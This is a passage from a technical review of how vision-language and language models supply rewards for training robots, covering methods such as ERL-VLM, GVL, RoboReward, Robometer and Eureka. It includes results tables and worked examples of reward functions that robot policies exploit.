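| RL-VLM-F | 61.7% |
| PLARE, same VLM labels | 70.0% |
| Same approach as PLARE, true labels | 78.3% |

RL-VLM-F barely beat CLIP here, perhaps because it was designed for policies that keep collecting new experience. PLARE, which drops the reward model, scored about eight points higher, and perfect labels would have added about eight more. PLARE also cut training from 1.3 hours to 0.4, a small reduction compared with the 10 hours the VLM took to label 10,000 pairs. The drawback is that PLARE leaves no separate reward model to inspect, and being able to inspect one was among the advantages Leike and colleagues hoped for.

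### Ratings and rankings

Comparisons have other drawbacks. Each one requires the VLM to process two attempts, and when both are equally bad, the VLM may report a difference that doesn't exist. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025, from the same group) therefore introduces ERL-VLM, a method in which the VLM rates one attempt at a time on a scale such as "bad", "average" and "good".

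Ratings bring two problems of their own. The first is that nearly every attempt early in training is bad, so a reward model can fit the labels well by predicting "bad" every time. ERL-VLM therefore includes every rating in each training batch and gives the rare ones more weight. The second problem is that some ratings are wrong. The usual logarithmic penalty is 4.6 for a label to which the reward model gave a probability of 0.01, against 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, so a wrong label that the model confidently rejects can outweigh several ordinary ones. ERL-VLM's most helpful change was to use the absolute error instead, which gives penalties of 1.98 and 1.00.

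With the same number of queries, ERL-VLM did best on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks. RL-VLM-F did about as well at opening a drawer but almost completely failed in a simulated kitchen with 20 tasks, where it had only about 75 comparisons per task. Four rating levels worked worse than two or three, though a finer scale could in principle carry more information. Two levels were best for sweeping a puck into a hole, which is either done or not, and three were best for opening a drawer.

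A ranking of several pictures can carry more still. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to put three, four or five pictures in order of progress. They fitted the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best picture, then of the best of those left, and so on. If three pictures have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

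e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

Each policy trained for 100,000 steps. The success rates are averages over five runs, and the oracle stands for perfect feedback:

| Feedback | VLM calls per run | Drawer open | Door close | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, analysis then label (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Pairs, label only | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Lists of three | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
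| Lists of four | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of five | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Oracle | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Lists seem to work better for the door and worse for the drawer, but results varied so much between runs with the same settings that these differences may be due to chance. The analysis step, which had helped on three of four tasks in 2024, doubled the number of calls without a clear benefit. On the door and the button, every kind of VLM feedback performed much worse than the oracle.

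Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single list of three per round on the drawer task, which needs only 182 calls. Average success fell to 49%, with runs ranging from 0% to 85%. The method was sensitive to the camera position, and the researchers had to try several setups to find tasks that worked. In a preliminary test on another task, a small open model produced no successful policies.

### Showing the motion

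Most of these methods give the VLM still pictures. Two attempts that end with the same clean table can produce identical final pictures, even if the arm swung within a centimetre of the glasses in one of them. Sending more frames helps, but it makes each request slower and more expensive. PLARE uses the first, middle and last frames of each clip.

*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the path of the robot's hand on the final picture, as a line that starts bright yellow and darkens with time. When two attempts had nearly the same outcome, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's comparisons from 68% to 84%. A line on a flat picture still leaves out some information, such as a direct view of how high the arm was when it crossed the glasses.

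VARP also changes how the reward model learns. The usual penalty for disagreeing with the VLM's labels gets a second term:

penalty = disagreement with labels − λ × (average total reward of the current policy's attempts)

The number λ sets the strength of the new term, which Singh and colleagues intend to keep the reward in line with what the policy can do as it improves. On three robot-arm tasks, the path drawings and the new term together raised success from below 50% to around 80%. The researchers tested the term by itself only with comparisons based on the true reward, where it also helped. They say it prevents reward hacking, but there is some reason to doubt this because the term, taken alone, favours any reward function that scores the policy's current behaviour highly, whether or not the user wanted that behaviour.

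### Estimating progress without counting frames

A VLM can also estimate how complete the task is in every frame of a video. Asked to do this for frames in their normal order, it tends to return a steadily rising series of percentages, even for a failed attempt. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, suggest that the order itself gives the model a shortcut. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the shortcut by shuffling the frames:

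1. The computer takes 30 frames from the video and shuffles them.
2. It sends the VLM the task description, the true first frame and the shuffled frames. The first frame is necessary because many videos would look just as plausible backwards, such as one of a drawer opening.
3. The VLM gives each frame a percentage from 0 to 100, with its earlier answers in view.
4. The computer puts the percentages back in the original order.

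To check the estimates, the researchers measured how well the ranking of the percentages matched the true order of the frames in videos of skilled demonstrations. This value-order correlation is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for an exact reversal, and around 0 for random answers. On one large robot dataset, GVL averaged 0.74, while asking about each frame separately gave −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for two-armed robots, GVL's median was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example.

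Failed attempts tend to contain repeated or aimless movements, so their frames are harder to put in order. Ma and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt as successful if its correlation was above 0.5. In simulation, 71% of the attempts accepted this way were successes. When they gave the same model the whole video and asked the yes/no question, the figure was 33%. Policies that imitated only the attempts accepted using the yes/no question often did worse than policies that imitated all the attempts.

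On seven tasks with real robots, the researchers used the estimated progress to give more weight to the useful parts of human demonstrations. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two, where the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. GVL is also a poor fit for stirring or wiping, because the frames of a repetitive task have no unique order.

*OpenGVL* (2025) turned the shuffled-frame exercise into a public benchmark and used it to find faulty recordings in robot datasets. Open models have generally done badly at it. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.22 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They suspected that the open model understood the videos well enough but had trouble writing suitable numbers. So they gave it the video up to a certain point, along with a statement that the robot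 completes the task, and measured the probability that its next word would be "True". Repeating this for longer stretches of the video produced a progress curve with a correlation of 0.87.

A high correlation alone proves little, because a method that only counted frames would score 1 on successful videos. Chen and colleagues also paired finished videos with the wrong instructions and found that the score depended on the instruction. Their method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, and with Gemini it did worse than GVL, possibly because Gemini's interface forces every request into a chat format.

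### What each question costs

| Question | Calls to the model | Most it can convey | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it succeed? | 1 per attempt | 1 bit | No credit for partial progress |
| Which of two pictures is better? (RL-VLM-F) | 2 per pair | 1 bit per usable label | Misses motion; discards ties |
| How good is this attempt, on three levels? (ERL-VLM) | 2 per attempt | 1.58 bits | Ratings are mostly "bad" at first |
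| What is the order of these five pictures? | 1 per list | 6.9 bits | Misses motion; similar pictures are hard to rank |
| How complete is each shuffled frame? (GVL) | 1 per video | 30 percentages | Needs the whole video and a task that moves in one direction |
| How likely is "True"? (TOPReward) | 1 per stretch of video | 1 probability | Needs the model's internal probabilities |

The bit counts in the table are upper limits, and wrong answers reduce them sharply. The number of calls is a better guide to how much computing a question takes, although a call with 30 frames takes more than a call with two. All of the questions take too much computing to ask at every step of a long training run. RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM avoid this by asking about a sample and training a small reward model to score the rest. GVL is better suited to sorting and weighting recorded attempts.

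Pictures also lack evidence that a person doing the job would rely on, such as the resistance of a peg as it slides into place or the click at the end. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, but the models received only the instruction and the pictures.

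## What does training a reward model on robot failures add?

General-purpose VLMs tend to score failed attempts too highly. Training them further on robot recordings labeled with correct scores could help, but people mostly record robots succeeding. Open X-Embodiment, for example, is a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, made up of demonstrations for policies to imitate. A reward model trained only on these recordings could score them correctly by giving every video full marks, without learning to recognize failure.

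### Turning successes into failures

*RoboReward* (January 2026) makes use of the fact that a video only counts as a success relative to an instruction. The researchers kept the video and changed the instruction, which they call counterfactual relabelling:

1. A VLM describes a successful video in detail. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove.
2. A language model proposes other instructions that the same video satisfies only partly or not at all. "Place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit, because the robot did at least move the pepper. "Clean the pot on the stove" earns none.
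3. A VLM checks that each new instruction makes sense for the scene and has the right score. The computer discards those that fail the check.

The researchers also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction. A video that stops with the pepper in mid-air shows an unfinished attempt.

Every video gets a progress score from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several smaller ones, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The researchers chose this scale after a test in simulation, where policies learned much faster from a model trained to predict progress than from one trained to predict success or failure. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people find them easier to apply consistently.

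*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces the model's prompt, which includes the instruction to "judge only the final state". A near miss with the wine glasses would therefore not lower the plate robot's score.

The researchers used 45,072 scored videos to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The videos included some natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results. To see what each kind of data contributed, they retrained the smaller model without some of it. The errors below are mean absolute errors, so an error of 1 means the model's scores were one level off on average.

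| Training data for the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| No robot reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations only | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| Everything except the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the artificial failures made the model worse overall than no training. It had probably learned to give a 5 to videos from every source except RoboArena. But adding the artificial failures made almost no difference to how the model did on RoboArena's natural failures. The failures in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same relabelling and cutting as those in the training data, so part of the overall improvement comes from training on the same kind of question.

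### Scores on the benchmark and on a real robot

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 trajectories from 14 types of robot, and a person verified every score. Of the 22 models tested, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, while Gemini 3 Pro had 0.851 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, had 0.906. No model did well on every group of recordings. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one group to 1.366 on another, and RoboReward 8B's reached 1.394 on a two-armed robot.

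The researchers then used three sources of reward to improve a policy on a real robot arm, on two tasks that the reward models had not seen. Each reward came at the end of an attempt. The success rates are from 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
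| A person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and the person on the monkey task (10 successes against 15) could be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini (10 against 2) is less likely to be due to chance.

A difference of about a quarter of a level in average error thus accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned. In simulation, the researchers found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Most of those reward models were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, and the correlation may be weaker between models that make different kinds of mistakes. Average error also counts a false positive the same as any other error of the same size.

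### Learning from failures without scoring them

Robots produce plenty of natural failures, but these are hard to score frame by frame. If a robot lifts a cup, drops it, and nudges it towards the shelf, it is hard to say whether the task is 30% or 50% done. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* (March 2026) uses such comparisons to learn from failed attempts that have no scores.

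The researchers assembled RBM-1M, a set of just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, plus some videos of people. It includes failures from real policies and from simulators. During training, the model sees an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, and the training penalty is the sum of three losses:

- The progress loss applies to frames of the first video. In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should get 0.5.
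- The preference loss applies to the pair. It is the usual logarithmic penalty on the model's choice of the better video.
- The success loss also applies to frames of the first video. The target is 0 before the robot has finished the task and 1 once it has.

An unscored failure can thus affect training through the preference loss alone. The model reads both videos together before choosing, instead of scoring them separately for the Bradley–Terry formula. A Bradley–Terry version was much worse at ranking attempts when tested.

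The pairs come from three sources, and nobody has to compare videos by hand. Some pairs show better and worse attempts at the same task. Others show two different tasks but include the instruction for only one. The target progress for the other video is 0, however well the robot performed. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so the model cannot pick the right one just by recognising the laboratory.

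The third source is rewound video, which plays part of a successful recording forwards and then backwards. For example, a ten-frame recording of a plate travelling to the sink might become frames 1 to 6 followed by 5, 4 and 3. The plate appears to go back towards the table, and the target progress rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. This imitates a robot undoing its own work, which happens often in reinforcement learning but almost never in demonstrations.

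### What the failures changed

The researchers tested Robometer on recordings from three universities that were not in its training data, including some from robots that were also absent from that data. One test used value-order correlation, which measures whether estimated progress rises over time in successful videos. Another measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Its score, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

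| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Average reward for success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation hardly changed. A model trained only on successes can follow a successful attempt almost perfectly and still give a failed one nearly the same reward. Most of the improvement in ranking came from adding comparisons, before the model had seen any natural failures. When the researchers removed one kind of pair at a time from the full training, removing the rewound videos lowered τ the most, to 0.48. Removing the pairs of better and worse attempts lowered it only to 0.59.

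Another test paired every video with every instruction. With five videos of five different tasks, a good reward model gives a high reward to the video that matches the instruction and almost none to the other four. If it gives 0.9 to the match and 0.3 to each of the others, 43% of the total reward goes to the right video. A model that ignored the instruction would average 20%. Robometer separated matches from mismatches more clearly than the other models compared.

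Robometer also outranked two earlier reward models trained on robot data. VLAC, which estimates the progress between two frames on a scale from −1 to 1, had a τ of 0.08. Robo-Dopamine, which adds up many such "hops" between frames, had a τ of 0.45, although the researchers ran it without the goal image it normally receives. TOPReward, which uses an untrained model, scored 0.13, and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data still reached 0.55, so some of Robometer's lead came from its training method.

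### From reward to robot

Robometer's main robot experiment started with a policy that moved a bowl from a dish rack to the table in 20% of attempts. The reward at each step was the estimated progress (from 0 to 1) minus 1, and an attempt ended when the estimated probability of success passed 0.6. If the reward were progress alone, the robot could hold the bowl just above the table and keep receiving 0.9 per step. Subtracting 1 makes the reward for waiting there −0.1 per step, so the robot does better by finishing.

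With rewards from Robometer, the policy succeeded in 85% of attempts after at most 45 minutes of training. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, it succeeded in only 55%, because RoboReward often rewarded failures. Of the 51 training attempts it counted as successes, 45 were false positives, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer counted 18 successes, all of them correct.

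In a two-stage task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A VLM split the task into stages, and the reward model decided when to move on to the next stage. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot. The policy trained with RoboReward then dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

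*TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a similar mistake. A robot told to put an onion in a big pot left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. RoboReward 4B gave this a 4 and RoboReward 8B gave it a 5. Versions of Qwen3-VL without the robot training also gave it a 5, so training on relabelled instructions did little to correct this error.

Robometer was also useful for training on fixed mixtures of good and bad recordings, where its rewards led to about 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. It helped pick useful clips out of unlabelled recordings as well. In detecting failures in 100 new attempts, it had an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini.

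These are all failures to do what the instruction describes. The researchers did not train Robometer to recognise dangerous states, and they suggest adding a separate output for them. Underspecified descriptions are also still a problem. In one example, Robometer's estimate of progress on "Make coffee" stalled or fell during a successful attempt, but rose steadily once the instruction spelled out the steps.

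### Newer general models

The general models in RoboReward's benchmark date from 2025. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, tested newer ones in October 2026 alongside Flora-Rewarder, an open reward model from NVIDIA. They trained it on human labels for completed tasks, for the quality of individual actions, and for rubrics that a user can write for a new task. The table combines their results with figures from the earlier papers:

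| Model | Trained to reward robots? | Error on RoboRewardBench | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | Yes | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 0.554 | 0.82 |
| RoboReward 8B | Yes | 0.665 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K3 | No | 0.682 | 0.64 |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.75 (version trained on RoboReward's data) | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.780 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0.833 | 0.63 |
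| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.882 | 0.63 |

GPT-6 Astra beat both specialised models from early 2026 without any training for the job. Most of the other general models matched Robometer at ranking attempts but made larger errors than RoboReward 8B when scoring them. Flora-Rewarder's advantage over GPT-6 Astra in scoring came from partly completed tasks. In one of these, a robot had to knock a bottle off a table but only toppled it. The correct score was 3, but GPT-6 Astra gave it a 1. Small differences in the table mean little, because the number of frames and other settings varied. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse here than the much older GPT-5 mini did in January.

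Prompts can also make up for some of the missing training. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that a VLM gives failed attempts too much credit partly because the instruction suggests what it should see. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it that the robot was unfolding it. The model wrote code that rewarded pixel changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

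Their method separates describing the attempt from judging it:

1. A VLM lists the objects in the scene, both relevant and irrelevant ones.
2. A second request asks for a description of what the robot does, using that list but without the instruction.
3. A third request supplies the instruction and the description. The model first states what the world would look like if the robot had succeeded, and then scores each moment against that statement.

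On Robometer's ranking test, these steps together raised τ from 0.49 to 0.63 for one Gemini model. Without the list of objects, the description often left out things that mattered for the task, and τ fell to 0.46, below the ordinary prompt's score.

Memmel and colleagues also trained a real robot to put fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. Training with their reward raised the success rate to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, it ended at 5%, because TOPReward gave high rewards for the cone as well as the banana. But their method can reward only what the description captures, and a gap of a few millimetres between a peg and its hole is hard to put into words.

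Flora-Rewarder's labels for individual actions may matter most to the owner of the wine glasses. It marks each half-second of a video as normal, suboptimal or a failure, and failures include unsafe or destructive events. A later recovery does not cancel an earlier failure, so if a robot broke a glass and then cleared the table, the breakage would still be marked as a failure. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the failure steps and wrongly flagged about 11% of the normal ones. GPT-6 Astra found none of the failure steps, and no other general model found more than 11.7%.

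GPT-6 Astra was nearly as good as Flora-Rewarder at flagging bad actions in general, so it apparently noticed many of the mistakes but classed them as less serious. The benchmark is NVIDIA's own, and Flora-Rewarder had probably learned which mistakes the company's labellers count as serious. But that is also a reason to train a reward model on failures, because people differ about how serious a mistake is, and examples can show a model the standard they want it to apply.

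Cost is another reason. Leng and colleagues estimated that captioning video, a related task, costs $0.72 per hour of video with their own models and $88.49 with GPT-6 Astra.

### Do these models learn the task or the scene?

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pixels* that trained reward models memorise what the training scenes look like and give unreliable scores when the camera moves or the object changes colour.

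Their alternative, which is also called FLORA but has nothing to do with NVIDIA's, needs five successful demonstrations. Software tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions and discards the rest of the picture. A language model writes a short program that turns the positions into a progress number φ, and an optimiser tunes the constants in the program. The extra reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

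γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Progress earns reward and losing progress costs it, so a robot that goes round in circles, like the CoastRunners boat, gains nothing. The published method also adds bonuses for milestones, so that dropping an object at the last moment doesn't wipe out all the credit for lifting it.

Xu and colleagues prove that the extra reward does not change which policy is best under the original success signal. Any misspecification in that signal remains, so their claim to eliminate reward hacking by construction is too strong.

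They compared their method with ReWiND, an earlier reward model trained partly on rewound videos. A real robot learned to open a box in 30 minutes, using rewards learned before the scene changed:

| Change to the scene | Successes with ReWiND | Successes with Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Box shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Box shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
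| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| First new box | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second new box | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

These are large differences, although ReWiND was also slower in the original scene, where it succeeded in 8 of 20 trials after 20 minutes and all 20 after 40 minutes. ReWiND is also a weak stand-in for the newest models. It uses a small network, and Robometer reports that this network's τ was only 0.01 when trained on all of RBM-1M. Xu and colleagues did not test RoboReward or Robometer.

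Their experiments also show that a reward model can learn to recognise failure without examples of it. They replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same tracked points from the same five successes. The network followed progress in successful attempts slightly better than the program, but its rank correlation on a mixture of good and bad attempts was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. A short program can express fewer patterns, which seems to have kept it from simply learning that progress rises with time. However, its reward penalises a robot when progress has to reverse, such as when the robot pulls back a jammed peg to try again.

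The evidence on larger models is mixed. Robometer's ranking results came from new scenes, cameras and robots, so it could not have produced them just by memorising its training pictures. But *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) found Robometer almost perfect on one set of simulated tasks and noticeably worse on two others, and suggests that the good result is due to similar recordings in Robometer's training data. Memmel and colleagues found that Robometer gave nearly the same reward to a robot that pressed the enter key and one that stopped just short.

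Robometer's lack of false positives in the bowl experiment did not carry over to harder cases either. *CriticHack* (2026) trained policies on Robometer's reward in scenes with a decoy object. In one setting with a near-red decoy, the robot went for the wrong object in 20% of attempts before training and 69% after.

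## Can a language model turn a description into reward code?

In a simulator, a language model can write the reward as a short computer program. The simulator already stores values such as the position of the gripper and the angle of a cabinet door, so the program can use them directly, whereas a VLM has to work out from pixels where things are. A person gives the model a sentence such as "open the cabinet" and a list of the available variables. The model writes the program, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to train a policy, and the model revises the program based on the results.

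Engineers have good reason to hand reward design over to a language model. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

### From filling in a form to writing freely

The approach took shape in 2023. At Google DeepMind, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, used GPT-4 in two stages. The first request expands the user's command into a description of the motion, following a template with blanks for choices and numbers. The second turns this description into settings for a reward with a fixed form:

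R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ measures how far one quantity is from its target, n turns that into a non-negative number, and wᵢ is a weight. For the height of a robot's body, r is the actual height minus the target. If the target is 0.5 metres, the body is at 0.3 metres and the weight is 10, the term subtracts 10 × 0.2 = 2 points from the robot's reward. GPT-4 chooses the targets and weights, but people wrote the list of terms.

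Yu and colleagues used a planner instead of training a policy. The planner works out the best short series of movements under the reward, carries out the first one and then plans again, so a user can see the effect of a command almost immediately and correct it. The system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills.

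A fixed list of terms limits the rewards a model can write. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, give the example of an office chair, whose surface no single point can describe. They let GPT-4 write the reward as any Python program. The prompt contained the instruction, a description of the environment as Python classes, some useful functions and, in some experiments, a solved example from a similar task. Running each program and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10% to almost zero. On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as or better than policies trained on rewards that experts had written and tuned.

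Text2Reward also has a step for human feedback. After training, a person watches a video of the policy and comments on it, without needing to see the code. In one case, the instruction told the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to lie down but didn't specify which way up. The person added that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay down correctly. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from 0 to nearly 100% when the first draft of the reward was written with the help of a solved example. Weaker first drafts improved less. The researchers gave these comments themselves, so it is unclear how well the step works for people who know less about robots.

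### Eureka's search

Eureka replaces the person's comments with an automatic search:

1. GPT-4 receives the task sentence and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the variables. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. The computer trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A separate function, called the fitness function, scores how well each policy did the task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with figures showing how each of its terms and the fitness score changed during training. It writes 16 new versions, and the process returns to step 2.

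For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, training up to 400 policies. GPT-4 uses the figures in step 4 to decide what to change. For example, if a term stayed flat throughout training, the policy was learning nothing from it, and GPT-4 might rescale or replace it.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and report that it beat human-written rewards on 83% of them. In their detailed results, it matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. That is also 83%, so the reported figure seems to include ties. Eureka was at a disadvantage because the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but it could try hundreds of reward programs on the same test used for the comparison. Combined with training in stages, it also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had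 achieved with a human-written reward.

Someone still has to write the fitness function. On 20 of the 29 tasks, it was a yes/no test of success, which is too sparse to make a good reward by itself. So Eureka takes an existing success test and finds a reward that is easier to learn from. Any flaw in the test carries over to the reward. If the test for the plate robot only checks that the plates are in the sink, the search can select a program that rewards the quickest route through the wine glasses.

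Newer searches have kept this arrangement. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores the five best programs found so far, because Eureka builds only on the best program of the latest round and can end a round with a worse program than it had before. R2E also gives the language model three jobs: inventing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining two good programs. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, the human-written reward scored 0.12, Eureka 0.38 and R2E 1.00. These scores use the task's own measure of performance, which R2E also used to choose its programs.

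### A cabinet that never opens

A small invented example shows how a sensible-looking program can go wrong. Suppose the instruction is "open the cabinet" and the model writes this:

```python
def reward(touching_handle, door_open):
    r = 0.0
    if touching_handle:
        r += 0.5
    if door_open:      # the episode ends here
        r += 10.0
    return r
```

The first term is meant to guide the robot to the handle, and the second rewards it for finishing the job. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps, and the discount is 0.99, so each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before. Consider two policies that both have a hand on the handle from the start. One holds on for all 100 steps, and the other opens the door after 20:

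- Holding: 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 31.7
- Opening: 0.5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 9.1 + 8.2 = 17.3

Training with this reward code favours a policy that holds the handle, so the door stays shut. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026), generated reward code must compile, run, and reflect what the person meant. This code meets the first two requirements, which a computer can check automatically, but fails the third.

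Anyone who can read the code can find the fault before training. The agent receives 0.5 at every step, which can add up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. Opening the door ends those rewards and gives a single reward of 10. If a neural network had the same flaw, it would be spread over millions of weights, and nobody could find it by reading them.

The code also lets a designer check a fix. Raising the bonus from 10 to 30 makes opening the door worth 33.6, more than the 31.7 for holding the handle. But if someone later allows 200 steps per attempt, holding becomes worth 43.3 and the robot leaves the door shut again. Giving the 0.5 only once, when the robot first touches the handle, is safer. Even with the original bonus of 10, opening is then worth about 8.7 and holding 0.5, however long the attempt lasts.

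### When generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fault. Its policies had to solve puzzles in small grid worlds, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One generated program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the policy learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this reward flooding. The other common fault was misusing the environment's variables or actions, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for "pick up" and "drop".

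To correct such faults, they trained each policy briefly, for 500 attempts, and applied some simple rules to the results. If the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, for instance, the computer warned the language model about possible reward hacking. The model could revise its program up to three times before the full training of 3,000 attempts. These are average success rates over ten runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model:

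| Puzzle | No added reward | First draft | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (DoorKey 8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms (KeyCorridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava (LavaGap) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Finding a goal across four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first two puzzles have clear intermediate steps, and rewarding them helped a great deal. In the other two, the policy did best with no added reward. First drafts of the reward programs were also unreliable. On DoorKey, the researchers trained policies on five generated programs, with five random seeds each, and about 96% of the variation in success came from differences between the programs.

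Further tests cast doubt on the value of the diagnoses. When the model received the success rate and average reward but no advice about faults, revision produced 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With a standard list of common faults but no specific diagnosis, the figures were 87.6% and 70.7%, so much of the benefit came from telling the model what usually goes wrong. When the researchers put that list and a full description of the variables in the first prompt, later revision brought no statistically clear improvement in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles.

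The rules also raised false alarms. Wang and colleagues tried the method on simulated running and hopping, which have no success test, so the recorded success rate was always zero. The rules therefore flagged reward hacking every time, and the language model then removed reward terms that had been working.

### Watching what the robot does

Statistics can hide an unwanted behaviour that passes the success test. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka produced a reward that made the humanoid throw the package to the target instead. The figures Eureka passes to the language model are similar for a throw and a push, so the model could not distinguish the two from these figures.

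Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds a VLM that watches the results:

1. The VLM splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward programs, with a term for each subtask.
2. The computer trains a policy on each program and records videos.
3. The VLM scores every subtask in every video from 0 to 1 and explains each score.
4. The program with the highest average score goes forward. The VLM rewrites unclear subtasks and revises the code to deal with the failures it described.

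In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest against the package. The VLM scored "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5 and reported only weak hand contact. The revised program multiplied the reward for moving the package by whichever hand's contact was weaker, so moving the package gave no reward if either hand came off.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how closely the final policies followed the instruction in videos, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They measured success with each benchmark's own yes/no test.

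| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
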